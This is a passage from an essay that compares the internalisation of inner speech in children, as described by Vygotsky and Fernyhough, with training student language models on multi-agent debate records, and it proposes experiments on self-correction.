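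The comparison is weaker for abbreviation. When inner speech shrinks to "no, on 30", it keeps the objection and drops what the thinker already knows. A distilled trace may be short only because its first answer was right, so there was no objection to condense. Removing speaker labels from a transcript and trimming the text is also closer to Watson's account, in which the same speech gets quieter, than to Vygotsky's, in which speech changes structure to serve a new use.

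Length and dialogue may be separate. The editorial *Exploring the Nature, Content, and Frequency of Intrapersonal Communication* describes a model of inner speech by Grandchamp and colleagues that treats them as different dimensions. A short thought can contain two viewpoints, and a long trace can repeat "wait" many times without introducing a second one.

The correspondence between a retained viewpoint and a learned critique matters most for self-correction. There is a little evidence that how people address themselves makes a difference on its own. One study found that participants who imagined advising themselves with "you" were more motivated and did better on anagrams than those who used "I", although the researchers couldn't confirm what participants had said to themselves. Self-debate does something similar when it labels one of the student's answers as another agent's.

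However, changing the label doesn't add knowledge. An imagined B knows only what the student knows, so a retained viewpoint is most useful when the student has learned a rule but sometimes fails to apply it. Agents can also resemble Piaget's marble players. They can read and comment on one another's answers without taking in the reasons, and a student that copies their talk may learn to do the same.

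### Where a student differs from a child

A child takes part, with her own goals, in the conversations she later carries on alone. The girl with the jigsaw wants to finish it. When she picks up the wrong piece, her father asks about that piece, and she can see at once whether his advice works. A student model trained on *MAGDi*'s graphs or AgentArk's traces learns from a record of others discussing a problem that it did not attempt. Vygotsky's experiments suggest that this difference matters, since most children stopped talking to themselves when nobody nearby could understand them. If private speech depends so heavily on a possible listener, training on a record of a discussion may be a poor substitute for taking part in one.

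Reinforcement learning restores some of this, because the student attempts the problem itself. But a reward for the final answer doesn't show the student which step was wrong, the way a parent would.

The causes of abbreviation differ as well. In Vygotsky's account, people leave words out because they already know what the words would refer to. The length reward in Debate, Train, Evolve favours shorter responses regardless of what they leave out. According to Fernyhough, people can also return to the expanded form when a problem gets difficult, but a student model that has lost reward for long answers may have learned not to.

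Finally, a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer, as GPT-3.5's false criticism in the gift-bag problem suggested. The same is partly true of human inner speech, since people can often reason just as well when experimenters block it. But a model may act on a useless objection and change a right answer.

### Predictions and limits

An experiment could test whether taking part matters by using two copies of a student. One, the participant, would debate and train on its own exchanges. The other, the observer, would train on the same records with the same method. Each would then review a mixture of right and wrong answers alone. The analogy predicts that the participant will correct more of the wrong answers without spoiling more of the right ones. As the copies drift apart, the observer would increasingly train on the other copy's mistakes rather than the kind it makes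 itself, so the experiment would also test the mismatch that Kumar and colleagues found.

The blocking experiments suggest another test. The experimenter could stop a trained student from writing sentences that question an earlier step, and in a control condition stop it from writing equally many sentences of another kind. Like foot-tapping in the human experiments, the control shows how much harm the interference itself causes. If the student's criticism helps to correct its answers, its correction rate should fall more when it can't question earlier steps than in the control condition.

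Fernyhough's account also predicts that a student will be brief on easy problems and argue at greater length on hard ones. The evidence from reasoning models is mixed. Kim and colleagues found more argument on harder problems, but Kang and colleagues found more rechecking on easier ones.

Children internalise speech gradually, so it may also help to remove the other agents gradually. A designer who includes other agents' answers in the training prompts, as Samanta and colleagues did, could shorten those answers during training until only the question remained, and compare the result with removing them all at once. If the analogy holds, the gradual method should work better, provided that the student starts to supply the missing objections itself.

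A student could pass these tests without developing inner speech as a child does, because training on its own mistakes might work for reasons unrelated to dialogue. Failure would not count against Vygotsky's theory either, since children don't learn to talk to themselves by raising the probability of recorded sentences. Even if his theory were entirely right about children, a designer would still have to measure the student's correction and spoiling rates.
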